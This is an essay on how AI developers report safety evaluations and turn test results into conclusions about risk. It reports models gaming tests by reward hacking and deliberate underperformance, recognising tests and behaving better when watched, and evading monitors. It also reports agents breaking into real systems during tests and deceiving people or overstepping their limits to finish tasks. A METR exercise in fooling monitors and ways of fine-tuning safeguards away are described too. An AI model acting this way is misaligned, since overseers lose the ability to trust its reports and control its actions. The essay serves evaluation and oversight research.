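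Even a small error rate can affect many people. Suppose a service receives a million biology requests, of which 100 are harmful. A filter that catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 2% of the others stops 95 harmful requests and about 20,000 harmless ones, so more than 99% of the requests it blocks are harmless.

Developers can usually make a filter stricter, which reduces harmful answers but increases refusals of harmless requests. If a new version cuts harmful answers from 4% to 2% and still refuses 1% of harmless requests, the filter has improved. If it now refuses 6% of them, the developer may only have made the filter stricter. Both rates must come from the same version at the same strictness setting, or a developer could report each rate from the setting where it is lowest.

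The measured rate of wrongful refusals also depends on which harmless requests are tested, since almost any filter will let through a question about photosynthesis. A report should give a separate rate for legitimate requests that resemble dangerous ones, such as a vaccine researcher's, because these are the most likely to be wrongly refused.

### What changes when the weights are public

The developer applies filters and account bans on its own servers, so anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without them. Refusal training comes with the weights, but users can remove it. When Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 models to stop refusing, the models refused far less and kept their scores on the multiple-choice chemistry questions. For an open-weight model, the "no safeguards" result is therefore close to what users can get. The results for the full system apply only to the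 developer's hosted service.

Hours spent bypassing a filter also mean little for such a model. The developer should instead report the model's scores after testers have tried to fine-tune its safeguards away, and the data, compute and skill this took.

Some developers leave dangerous material out of the training data to limit what the model can reveal. In October 2026, AISI reported that this worked well in open-weight protein models but that fine-tuning might undo it. Developers who use this method should report scores from before and after fine-tuning on the missing material. Otherwise, a low score before fine-tuning might convince readers that the ability is gone when a user could restore it.

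Testing closed models without safeguards also gives some warning of what open models may soon do. In July 2026, AISI found that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In December, GPT-6.2 Astra broke into AISI's hardest simulated company network in all 12 attempts. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* notes that the tested models lacked the public versions' guardrails against cyberattacks. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the network also had no human defenders. The 12 successes are therefore poor evidence of what an ordinary OpenAI customer could do to a real company that month. But if the gap stays about the same, anyone may be able to download a model with similar abilities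 and without OpenAI's filters within about seven months of GPT-6.2 Astra's release.

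## Which limitations should be stated, and how?

GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successful attacks were on a network without human defenders, so they may overstate what the model could do to a company whose security staff are on duty. Only more attempts against a defended network could measure the difference.

A developer that states a limitation should name the flaw, say whether it pushes the score up or down, estimate by how much, and say which conclusion would change. Stock disclaimers rarely get past the first step. "Our evaluations may not capture the model's full capabilities" is true of every test of every model. In the intrusion example, the developer could write this instead:

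> We stopped each attempt after 300 commands or two hours, which can only have lowered the score. We reran the 16 attempts that reached a limit, this time allowing 1,200 commands and eight hours, and five succeeded, which would raise the score from 62% to 64.5%. If the other 11 also succeeded with still more time, the score would reach our 70% cutoff and we would require stronger safeguards.

A critic can now object that a criminal has weeks, not eight hours.

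Stating which way a limitation biases a result, but not by how much, can leave out most of what readers need to know. According to *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, Anthropic reported a score of 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6 where METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measured 0.51. Readers who see only "lower bound", as in OpenAI's o3 card, can't tell whether to expect a gap that large or one of a single point.

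When nobody can estimate the size of a flaw, the developer can still calculate how large it would have to be to change the conclusion. The intrusion score reaches the cutoff with 16 more successes, so a faulty autograder would change the conclusion if it had wrongly failed 16 of the 76 unsuccessful attempts, or about one in five. A developer that has checked a sample of those attempts will know whether that error rate is plausible.

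### Measuring the wrong thing

*What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) recommends asking what the testers measured in a safety test and which claims that supports. In its example from biology, a paper claims that a treatment suppresses production of a protein because treated cells contain less of it. But the cells would also contain less if they were breaking the protein down faster.

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026) similarly cautions that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on tests that people built. The post defines a safety evaluation as a measure of whether a model's response makes harm more or less likely, and how severe the harm would be. This covers requests for something harmful as well as risky questions from people who mean no harm, such as what the right dose of a drug is.

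A refusal rate is a poor measure of how well a model responds to users in crisis. A person with suicidal thoughts may need a kind answer and directions to human help, and a model that declines to talk provides neither. Anthropic writes, "When a user is in crisis, simply declining to engage is, itself, a failure" (quoted in Ryan, *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*).

Suppose testers send two models 100 messages from people in crisis. The first model refuses all of them. The second gives 90 appropriate, supportive answers, refuses eight times and gives two harmful answers. The first model ranks higher if the measure is refusals (100% to 8%), but the second ranks higher if the measure is appropriate answers (90% to 0%). Neither measure shows the two harmful answers, which should be reported separately. In *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, Anthropic asks researchers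 seeking its grants to count both harm and excessive refusal as failures.

*How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reports that 79% of safety benchmarks score safety only as pass or fail and ignore how severe a failure is. It also warns that halving a model's toxicity score doesn't necessarily halve the harm.

Single-question tests miss requests whose purpose emerges slowly. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes an example from Anthropic's post in which a user gradually presents a romance scam as help for a widowed relative who wants a financially secure partner. Each question looks harmless, so only a test of the whole conversation would catch the scam. Also, if an answer includes a warning, an autograder may pass it despite its harmful information, which makes the model look safer than it is.

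The choice of scenarios has a similar effect. Transluce, a research organisation, simulated over 50,000 conversations between users in a mental health crisis and 77 versions of models released between May 2024 and July 2026. Newer models responded much better to users in obvious crisis but still sometimes struggled with stories and role play about suicide. A system card that reported only obvious crises would overstate how safe the model is for a teenager who asks for a story about suicide.

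### Faulty questions

In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems in which models repair faults in real software. The audit examined 138 problems that models often failed to solve, and found that at least 59.4% of them had flawed test cases, which reject correct solutions. OpenAI chose the problems most likely to be faulty, so this rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The flaws it found affect about 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%.

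These faults limit how high a model can score. If no correct solution could pass any of the 82 faulty problems, a perfect programmer would score 84%. A fault that makes a model look weak on a coding leaderboard would make it look safe on a test of dangerous abilities, so developers have the most reason to audit the questions a model fails on that kind of test.

Replacing a faulty benchmark doesn't always solve the problem. OpenAI also estimated that 30% of SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same kind, is broken. A developer that still uses it should report two scores, one on the full set and one on the questions it has checked. If both scores lead to the same conclusion about risk, the faults matter little.

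### Cheating on the test

A model can also pass a test without doing the task, for instance by finding the expected answers or exploiting a gap in the scoring software. Researchers call this reward hacking. Its effect on the score depends on how testers handle the runs where they catch it.

METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task (in hours of skilled human work) that the model completes half the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR got 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored cheating. METR said the figures were not robust.

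Counting every cheated run as a failure gives a lower limit on ability, because the model might have completed some of those tasks honestly. Counting every one of these runs as a success assumes that the model would have completed all the tasks honestly. Excluding the runs avoids both assumptions but removes the tasks on which the model chose to cheat, which may be the hardest. None of these rules is obviously right, so a report should give the results under all three and the number of cheated runs.

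For some conclusions, it hardly matters how a developer counts runs in which the model cheated. Suppose the model cheated in 14 of its 124 successful break-ins on the practice servers. Its score would be 55% if those runs were counted as failures, 59% if they were excluded and 62% if they were counted as successes, and all three are below the developer's cutoff. But with a spread as wide as METR's, a developer could choose the figure that supports the conclusion it wants.

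Cheating also distorts comparisons between models, because some cheat far more often than others. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports rates measured by the safety company Gray Swan. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated at a rate of 0.8% across 25 scenarios, Claude Opus 5.5 at 4.1% and Gemini 3.8 Flash at 62.8%. These rates are also a safety result, since a company may not want to use an agent that fakes its work.

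### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic reported the direction of the effect on behaviour. The model recognised many of the tests of its conduct and "would generally behave unusually well after making this observation" (quoted in Tangermann, *Anthropic Safety Researchers Run Into Trouble*). Those tests therefore probably made it look better behaved than it was.

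The effect can also be the opposite. Anthropic suggested that earlier models may have recognised that a scenario was fictional and played along. A model that plays along may do things in a test that it would refuse to do in a real situation.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes a more elaborate measure that Anthropic used in the card for Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviews each transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

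The 43% is not the share of tests that the model recognised, because transcripts in which it noticed the test but did nothing differently score 5 or less, as do those with weak evidence. cheema's main complaint is that the card gives almost no estimate of how much, or in which direction, awareness changed the model's behaviour.

Even a rough bound would help. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of all transcripts, and awareness prevents all misbehaviour in the 43% of transcripts where it shapes a choice. All the misbehaviour then comes from the other 57%, where the rate is 1% / 0.57, or about 1.8%. If awareness instead shaped a choice in 90% of transcripts, the rate in the remaining tenth would be 10%. If a developer's conclusion would hold at 1.8% but not at 10%, the developer should tell readers that it depends on the 43% being about right.

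Anthropic acknowledges in its 2026 Risk Report that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, and that current methods of measuring this are imperfect, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. Models may also understand more about how Anthropic monitors them than the company thinks.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides its argument into numbered claims, which helps readers see which ones would be weaker if models recognised when they were being tested. Claim 3.4 is that severe, undetected misalignment across many settings is unlikely "given our alignment assessment", so it depends directly on tests that a model may recognise. Claim 3.1 rests on experience with earlier models, so it is independent of this flaw only if those models did not recognise their tests.

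Outside reviewers have also raised the issue. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Opus 4.6 and agreed with much of it, but saw a risk that awareness had weakened the alignment assessment. It also noted some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, and suspected that other cases remained undetected. A post from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of control over AI, goes further. Its author is unsure whether current techniques alone could reliably catch a misaligned leading model about a year later.

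Anthropic now builds some scenarios from real internal transcripts to make them more realistic. This should reduce models' awareness that they are being tested, but it doesn't measure how any remaining awareness affects their behaviour. Anthropic's November post distinguishes observational tests, which record how a model behaves, from causal tests, which show whether a particular change altered its behaviour. Measuring the effect of awareness requires a causal test. For example, a developer could run the same scenario in two versions, one realistic and one that is obviously a test, and report how often the model misbehaves in each.

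### Deliberate underperformance

A model that recognises a test of dangerous abilities might sandbag, or do badly on purpose, which makes it look less dangerous than it is. In the Risk Report, Anthropic considers that people could instruct a model to sandbag or that the model could choose to. The model might do so to improve its chances of release or to reduce the monitoring it faces.

According to the Opus 4.6 system card, as quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic randomly sampled 1,000 transcripts from the model's dangerous capability tests, including some from partly trained or helpful-only versions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then searched them for refusals, deliberate inaccuracy, low helpfulness, or signs that the model had considered any of these. Anthropic thinks a model is unlikely to sandbag without ever mentioning it in its visible reasoning, but thezvi doubts that this will stay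 true.

The doubt seems justified, because a grader that only reads transcripts can't distinguish a well-disguised deliberate mistake from a real one. A card that relies on such a check should state the assumption behind it and describe the check as evidence only against careless sandbagging.

### Leaked questions and tests that are too easy

A benchmark is contaminated if its questions, or close copies, were in the model's training data. The model may then remember answers it couldn't have worked out, which raises its ability score. The February audit also found that leading models had seen some SWE-bench Verified problems in training. Faulty test cases lower the score, and no one can tell from the total how far the two errors cancel out.

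In a test of refusals, contamination makes a model look safer than it is. The model may have learned to refuse the exact prompts in the test but still comply with a new request for the same thing. Anthropic's post recommends new and varied test data for this reason.

Developers can often estimate the effect of remembered answers by splitting the questions by date. Suppose that 60 of the 200 practice servers have flaws that people discussed online before the model's training data ended, and that the model broke into 48 of those (80%) and 76 of the other 140 (54%). In this threat model, the criminal attacks a clinic that hasn't repaired a well-known flaw, so the 80% is arguably the more relevant score, and it exceeds the 70% cutoff. The usual advice would be to trust the 54%, but whether remembered answers are a problem for the evaluation depends on what the attacker needs.

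A test can also be saturated, which means models score so close to the maximum that it can't distinguish a strong model from a stronger one. savvyoverthinking's critical blog post *Anthropic Published Yudkowsky’s Case* notes that Anthropic's card for Opus 4.6 described its tests of AI research ability as saturated and due to be dropped. The model also scored about 100% on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges.

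A saturated test can only understate a model's ability, and the score doesn't show by how much. The developer can still use the test to show that a model has the skill, but not to show that the model is below some higher level. The card should therefore name the evidence that has replaced the test in the risk assessment. If the developer is relying on staff opinion until a harder test is ready, the developer should disclose that.

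### Risks and versions that nobody tested

A card can report every test accurately and still omit a danger that no one designed a test for. *Declare and Justify* (2024) proposes that developers state and justify the assumptions behind their safety case, including those about the scope of testing. Anthropic's Risk Report does some of this by claiming that "Threat modeling is sufficient" (Claim 7). A critic can challenge that claim by naming a threat that the report left out. The developer of the intrusion benchmark could help critics do this by adding one line, such as "We did not test whether the model can trick clinic staff into revealing passwords, and our conclusion assumes that it adds little to what criminals can already do."

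Missing tests can also make a danger look greater than it is. The research institute Epoch AI examined developers' tests of biological risk and found that the tests arguably don't measure the physical obstacles to making a weapon. If so, a high score on written questions is weak evidence that an amateur could make one. Epoch AI still considered Anthropic largely justified in strengthening its precautions, because the tests made the danger plausible and a developer doesn't need proof before acting.

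The gap between a test and real use is harder to quantify. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that results are informative beyond the specific settings of the tests (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). Developers can at least compare test results with what happens after release, for example by checking whether a type of failure that was rare in testing is also rare in real conversations.

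Results can also be too high or too low if the tested model differs from the released one, a difference STREAM already asks developers to disclose. According to thezvi, METR tested an early version of the model behind Mythos 5.2 that "was stronger on AI R&D capabilities than the released model". METR's results therefore probably overstate the released model's ability in AI research.

The product around the model may also differ. Most outside evaluators query models through an API, a connection meant for programmers, while most consumers use an app. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave Transluce special access to study how the two differ. A developer can run this comparison itself, and should do so before presenting API results as evidence about the people who use its app.

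### Do incidents during testing belong in the card?

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face's real systems. Business Standard reports that the models had become focused on solving the test and tried to get information about it. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, with the earliest breach in April.

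One objection to putting such incidents in a system card is that they concern the company's security and may involve a model it never releases. An investigation can also take longer than preparing a card. Anthropic's *Alignment* page lists separate reports, one on cybersecurity incidents and another, from 9 October, on unintended actions in tests and internal use.

But an incident can affect the card's results. If an agent reached the internet during a test, it may have found the answers there, so the score needs a correction or at least a warning. The incident is also evidence of how the model behaves, perhaps better evidence than a staged scenario because the harm was real. Leaving it out would be hard to defend in a card that rates the risk of misalignment as low.

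An incident therefore belongs in the card if it involved the released model or a close relative, or if it affected a reported score. A short entry with a link to the full investigation is enough:

> On 9 July, an agent running an earlier version of this model left the practice network in our intrusion test through a misconfigured connection and logged in to a third party's server. We informed the owner, fixed the connection and removed three affected runs, which changed the score by less than one point. We count the login as unauthorised conduct in our assessment of misalignment.

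Developers should update their reports with incidents they discover after publication. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi says the month between the August report's cutoff date and its publication would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems long. Anthropic already corrects its system cards through a dated changelog, so it could add an incident there within days.

Later tests may also need a caveat about changed conditions. After its incidents, Anthropic temporarily stopped running many tests that give models internet access and began monitoring web search tests in real time. If a later model scores lower on a task that once allowed browsing, the loss of internet access may explain the drop. The system card should then give the date of the change and a score for the older model under the new conditions.

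## How should test results be turned into a conclusion about risk?

In the intrusion example, the developer wrote that its model scored 62%, "below our threshold, and we judge the risk of misuse to be low". The score measures how the model did on 200 practice servers, but the danger to clinics also depends on who wants to attack them, what stands in the way and how much damage an attack does. Even if the developer added the margin of error, the safeguards and every known limitation, the score would not show that the risk is low.

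To check the conclusion, a reader has to be able to follow six links, and any of them can fail:

| Link | In the clinic example | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | A criminal without computing training breaks into a clinic's server and demands a ransom | Criminals may find it easier to trick staff into revealing passwords |
| Capability | Guiding a beginner through a break-in from start to finish | The beginner may get stuck on something else, such as collecting the ransom |
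| Test result | 124 of 200 practice servers (62%) without safeguards | The practice servers may not resemble a clinic's |
| Safeguard | Refusal training and a filter, which cut the result to 6 of 200 on plain requests | One of four expert testers found a general bypass |
| Remaining risk | The number and cost of the attacks to expect after release | The estimate may miss users the filter doesn't cover |
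| Decision | Offer the model through a hosted service and keep the weights private | Someone may steal the weights |

### What a model can do and what may happen

"The model can break into most of our practice servers" is a capability finding. To reach a risk finding, the developer also needs to estimate exposure (here, how many would-be attackers can reach the model), likelihood and severity. Suppose 2,000 people with access to the service want to hold a clinic to ransom, one in 100 of them gets past the safeguards and completes an attack within a year, and each attack does $150,000 in damage. The developer should then expect 20 attacks and $3 million in damage a year. Publishing the weights would leave the model's test score at 62%, but it would remove the service's filter, and perhaps one in ten would then succeed. The expected total would rise to 200 attacks and $30 million in damage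 a year.

A real developer would have to estimate these inputs from crime records, account data and expert opinion, because no benchmark supplies them. The developer might only be able to give wide ranges.

Some of the 20 criminals would have succeeded without this model. If five of them could have succeeded with a rival's model, this model adds 15 attacks, which is its marginal risk. thezvi likes that Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covers both absolute and marginal risk. A report should give both, because each company's marginal risk can look small while the total risk grows.

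Exposure is easy to misjudge because safeguards may not cover everyone who uses a model. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an access path through which Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, ran for about two weeks without the classifiers that block dangerous biology requests. Anthropic closed the path the day it learned of it. Test results for those classifiers, however good, would not have applied to conversations on that path.

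### Ruling a capability in or out

A model that scores below a rule-out threshold almost certainly lacks a dangerous capability, and one that scores above a rule-in threshold almost certainly has it. McCaslin and colleagues give an invented example of a rule-out threshold, in which a developer registers in advance that a score below 60% on a multiple-choice test would be strong evidence against expert-level skill in laboratory troubleshooting. Novices with an undergraduate science education score 60%, and the developer thinks the test is much easier than helping in a real laboratory, so a model that scores lower than the novices is unlikely to match an expert there. A score of 60% or more would be only minor evidence that the model has the skill, and the developer would need to do more testing.

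The example doesn't specify whether only the score must fall below 60% or the whole 95% interval around it. Suppose the model scores 52%. On a test of 200 questions, the interval runs from 45% to 59%, so the developer can rule the capability out. On 50 questions, it runs from 38% to 66%, so the developer can't rule the capability out unless the model scores 46% or lower. A model whose true level is exactly 60% would score 52% or less about 16% of the time on 50 questions, but only about 1% of the time on 200. A developer should therefore publish the number of questions with the threshold and require the whole interval to fall below it.

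A narrow confidence interval doesn't support a conclusion about risk if the testers elicited the model's abilities poorly or the test was too hard. A model could fail an exam written for professors and still be able to help a beginner.

In the intrusion example, the developer treats a score of 70% as a sign that the model has the capability, but it never argued that a model scoring below 70% lacks it. Suppose its advisers think that only a score below 30% would rule the capability out. The model's score of 62% is then between 30% and 70%, so the developer should write "we cannot rule this capability in or out" instead of "below our threshold".

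*Section 2*, a summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a change in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing catastrophic risks. Version 3.0, from February 2026, puts less emphasis on rule-in and rule-out thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk. This makes sense if models now do well on every easy test, because they rarely score low enough to rule anything out. But an overall assessment has no visible threshold, so the developer has to explain in some other way what would have changed its mind.

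### The reasoning that STREAM asks for

STREAM has five criteria on interpretation, which a developer can meet once for a whole group of tests. The developer must state its conclusion about the model's abilities and risk, and how that conclusion affected its actions. For full marks, it must also explain how much each test contributed and describe any other important evidence. In McCaslin and colleagues' example, a study of how much the model helps novices is the primary evidence because it resembles real steps towards a weapon, while a multiple-choice benchmark is only supporting evidence. If a card lists nine reassuring results and three worrying ones without explaining how much each contributed, readers may just count them, although one of the three could matter more than all the others.

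The developer must also state which results would have changed the conclusion. To get full marks, it must disclose whether it registered this interpretation in advance, either publicly or with a credible third party. In the example, the developer tells the British and American government institutes before testing that it will raise the model's risk level if at least three of five conditions hold. Two of these are that the model raises novices' success rate by 30 percentage points and that testers bypass the safeguards at least 40% of the time.

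Registration makes it harder to change the threshold after seeing the score, and it lets outsiders find faults in the rule. Under this rule, for example, a model would keep its lower rating even if it raised novices' success by 80 points and its safeguards failed every time, as long as it met none of the other three conditions.

A developer may revise its interpretation later if it does so openly. Anthropic reworded its CB-2 threshold, which concerns novel chemical and biological weapons, in version 3.3 of its policy. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the old wording was about helping "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Under the new wording, a model must be able to stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of such a weapon. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, but the new threshold looks harder to meet. A developer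 that rewords a threshold could settle such doubts by stating whether any model would have crossed the old version but not the new one.

STREAM also asks for a forecast, because users often find ways to improve a model's performance after its release. The forecast should cover the next three to six months, or 12 to 24 months for a model with open weights. For full marks, the developer explains the forecast and estimates when a model in the same family might reach the next threshold. The developer in the example expects users to improve performance on most tasks by a factor of about 1.3 within three to four months. That gain would raise the intrusion score from 62% to about 81%, above the 70% cutoff.

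Developers should report how long the safety team had to consider the results before release, preferably in days. McCaslin and colleagues note that teams had only hours or a few days for some past releases.

Finally, the developer must report notable uncertainties and disagreements, or state that there were none. In the example, three of the eight members of the safety team dissent. An outside panel votes two to one to keep the rating, and the company's leaders decide to test the model again sooner than planned. This reporting requirement is probably the hardest criterion to enforce, because outsiders can't tell whether the team agreed or its objections were left out of the report.

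### Anthropic's conclusion on Claude Opus 5.5

In its card of 22 September 2026, Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities, which concern known chemical and biological weapons, but not CB-2 capabilities. It bases this judgment mainly on a comparison with Claude Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from that model across the tests, and it did not improve on several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying for CB-2 in Mythos 5.1. Anthropic concludes that these weaknesses limit how far Opus 5.5 can replace scarce human experts. It released the model with the same expanded biological safeguards as Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

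Comparing a new model with an older one saves work, but any mistake in the judgment about the older model carries over to the new judgment. Anthropic did not base that earlier judgment on any single score. Small differences can also add up. If each of five successive models scores three points higher than the last, the fifth scores 15 points above the model the experts first judged. Comparing each new model with one fixed reference model, as well as with its predecessor, would show the total increase.

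Anthropic gives a clearer condition for the automation of AI research. It reports that its internal measures show no sustained doubling of the pace of development that it can attribute to AI. Readers therefore know what kind of result would count against the conclusion, although only Anthropic can see the measures. Anthropic adds that external testing was consistent with this conclusion, and *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names METR and Frontier Design among the outside evaluators.

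### OpenAI's conclusion on GPT-6 Astra

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its counterpart to Anthropic's policy, a model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical real-world systems without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

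OpenAI's conclusion about Astra became firmer in less than a month. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it said it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It cited preliminary tests and expert assessments but published no scores. Despite the uncertainty, it paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it wrote that Astra "may meet" the threshold. By 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it had concluded that Astra did meet the threshold, and it released the model two days later.

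When a result falls between two thresholds and the risk cannot be ruled out, the cautious response is to give the model stronger protection until someone shows that it doesn't need it.

The September post contains evidence that outsiders can at least discuss. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Astra might have seen those flaws in training, so OpenAI built another test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws during the test. In tests led by experts, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. On a well-protected operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user account full control.

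These successes are strong rule-in evidence because they show that the model can build a working attack. But the Critical level refers to "many" systems, and OpenAI describes attacks on a browser and an operating system. OpenAI had to judge whether these examples were enough, and whether tests led by experts show that the model can work without help. Treating the level as reached was the safer choice because it led to stronger safeguards.

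OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests of attempts to bypass cyber safeguards, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a test modelled on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding infrastructure in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. OpenAI concludes that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", but it doesn't state what refusal rate would have been too low, which makes this conclusion harder to check.

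Some of the evidence points the other way. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of release, warns that Astra controls its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to reveal incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, which are one of the safeguards the release depends on, it could underperform on purpose without being detected. Later in September, AISI reported that Astra, with its cyber classifiers off, had attacked out-of-scope targets far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had found Astra far more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to stay within its authorised scope. The tests differed, so both findings may be correct, but readers had only OpenAI's when the model came out.

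| Link | Claude Opus 5.5 and novel weapons | GPT-6 Astra and cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | Public, with new wording since version 3.3 | Public, but OpenAI puts no number on "many" in its post |
| Test result | Public comparison with Mythos 5.1 | Public benchmark score and descriptions of successful attacks |
| Step from result to capability | Judgment that the model's weaknesses are disqualifying | Judgment that the successful attacks are enough |
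| Safeguards | Public statement that they match Fable 5.1's | Public refusal rates and a warning about monitoring |
| Decision to release | Judgment that the safeguards suffice | Judgment that the safeguards suffice |

### Safety cases and risk reports

A safety case sets out such judgments as a structured argument that links each essential piece of evidence to a claim, and the claims to a conclusion about safety. McCaslin and colleagues call safety cases an excellent example of explaining how evidence supports a conclusion, but far more detailed than a model report needs to be.

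For the clinic model, the top claim might be "Offering this model through our service adds little to the risk of ransom attacks on clinics". Three claims could support it: the filter stops nearly all beginners, the company notices and bans those who get through, and nobody can steal the weights. Laying out the claims lets readers calculate the chance that all of them hold. If the conclusion needs all three and each has an independent 90% chance of being true, that chance is only 73% (0.9³).

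Anthropic's risk reports are built in a similar way. The company piloted the format in a report on the state of risk in early summer 2025. It gave the full text to METR and an internal review team and asked both to comment on the redactions in the public version (Anthropic, 2025). The February 2026 policy made the reports regular and requires Anthropic to discuss how any "significantly more capable" new model affects the previous report.

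Anthropic ended the first report under this policy, in February 2026, with a "risk-benefit determination" that followed a section on the benefits of having Anthropic operate as a leading AI company. The final decision therefore depends partly on what Anthropic thinks it contributes to the world, which no model test can measure. In a later report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic rated the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models" and warned that it would have to speed up its work on safeguards to keep risks low. Reporting whether risk is rising or falling, as well as its level, is useful because a rating can stay the same through several increases in risk.

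The August 2026 report covers misalignment, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. thezvi finds it odd that cyberattacks are not among the core threat models. For misalignment, Anthropic sets out a threat model, eight main claims, a list of limitations and an overall assessment, followed by Claude's review of that assessment.

Claim 3 is that severe misalignment across many settings is "very unlikely" to have gone unnoticed. It rests on four weaker claims, each of which rates the danger as only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they can justify the stronger claim, but only if they are reasonably independent. Suppose the chance of such hidden misalignment is 20% at first, or odds of 1 to 4. Four independent pieces of evidence that each halve the odds reduce them to 1 to 64, a chance of about 1.5%. If all four share a flaw, such as a model's ability to recognise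 tests, and amount to only one piece of evidence, the odds fall only to 1 to 8, a chance of about 11%. A risk report should therefore explain what its supporting claims have in common and give a rough number for phrases such as "very unlikely".

### METR's argument about four companies

In May 2026, METR published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of whether AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that run on their own without human knowledge or permission. Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, a repost of METR's summary, groups the findings under means (what harm the agents could do), motive (why they might try) and opportunity (whether they could get away with it).

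To assess the agents' means, METR used six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and information about how the companies use agents. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that agents could complete software projects that take human experts days or weeks if progress was easy to check, but were much weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and anticipating an opponent.

To assess motive, METR relied on real incidents, including private ones that the companies reported to it, and rated them by how far an agent overstepped its limits and how much it deceived people. It gave little weight to benchmarks of models' tendencies and to staged demonstrations of misalignment. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the job or to make it look finished. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken extreme action to gain long-term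 power.

To assess opportunity, a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving model. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, but the monitors would have caught the plan almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes. METR concluded that it would be very hard for current models to do the same, because the most advanced models had to reason in writing on hard tasks and monitors can read that reasoning.

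METR concluded from these findings that agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. This conclusion is more useful than a rating of "low" alone, because readers learn how much harm METR thought possible and what would stop it.

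METR also forecast that more robust rogue deployments would become substantially more plausible within months. OpenAI found that Astra, a newer model, controls its written reasoning better, which weakens one step in METR's argument when it is applied to Astra. METR's conclusion still describes early 2026, but applying it to Astra would require checking that step again. METR thinks regularly assessing a whole company is a more promising way to address misalignment than assessing one model at its public release. That seems right for this threat, since companies use their models internally before they release them.

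### Can a tidy argument make weak evidence look strong?

Numbered claims and grades of likelihood make an argument look rigorous even if its evidence is poor. A section of Anthropic's February report argued that the catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating AI research was very low. METR (2026) reviewed the section, then reviewed it again with the changes it expected Anthropic to make. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) still found that the argument did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had cited a survey about the use of its model, which METR considered little evidence about the overall risk. METR's reasons included the sample size, the wording of the survey and earlier research showing that people give poorly calibrated answers to similar questions.

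The case also supports the reply to this objection. METR could identify the weak evidence because Anthropic had shown what the survey was supposed to prove. If Anthropic had written only "we judge the risk to be very low", the survey would have been just as weak, but outsiders could not have traced the problem to it. However, the reply holds only if expert critics examine the argument. thezvi notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an external review of the August report but had not.

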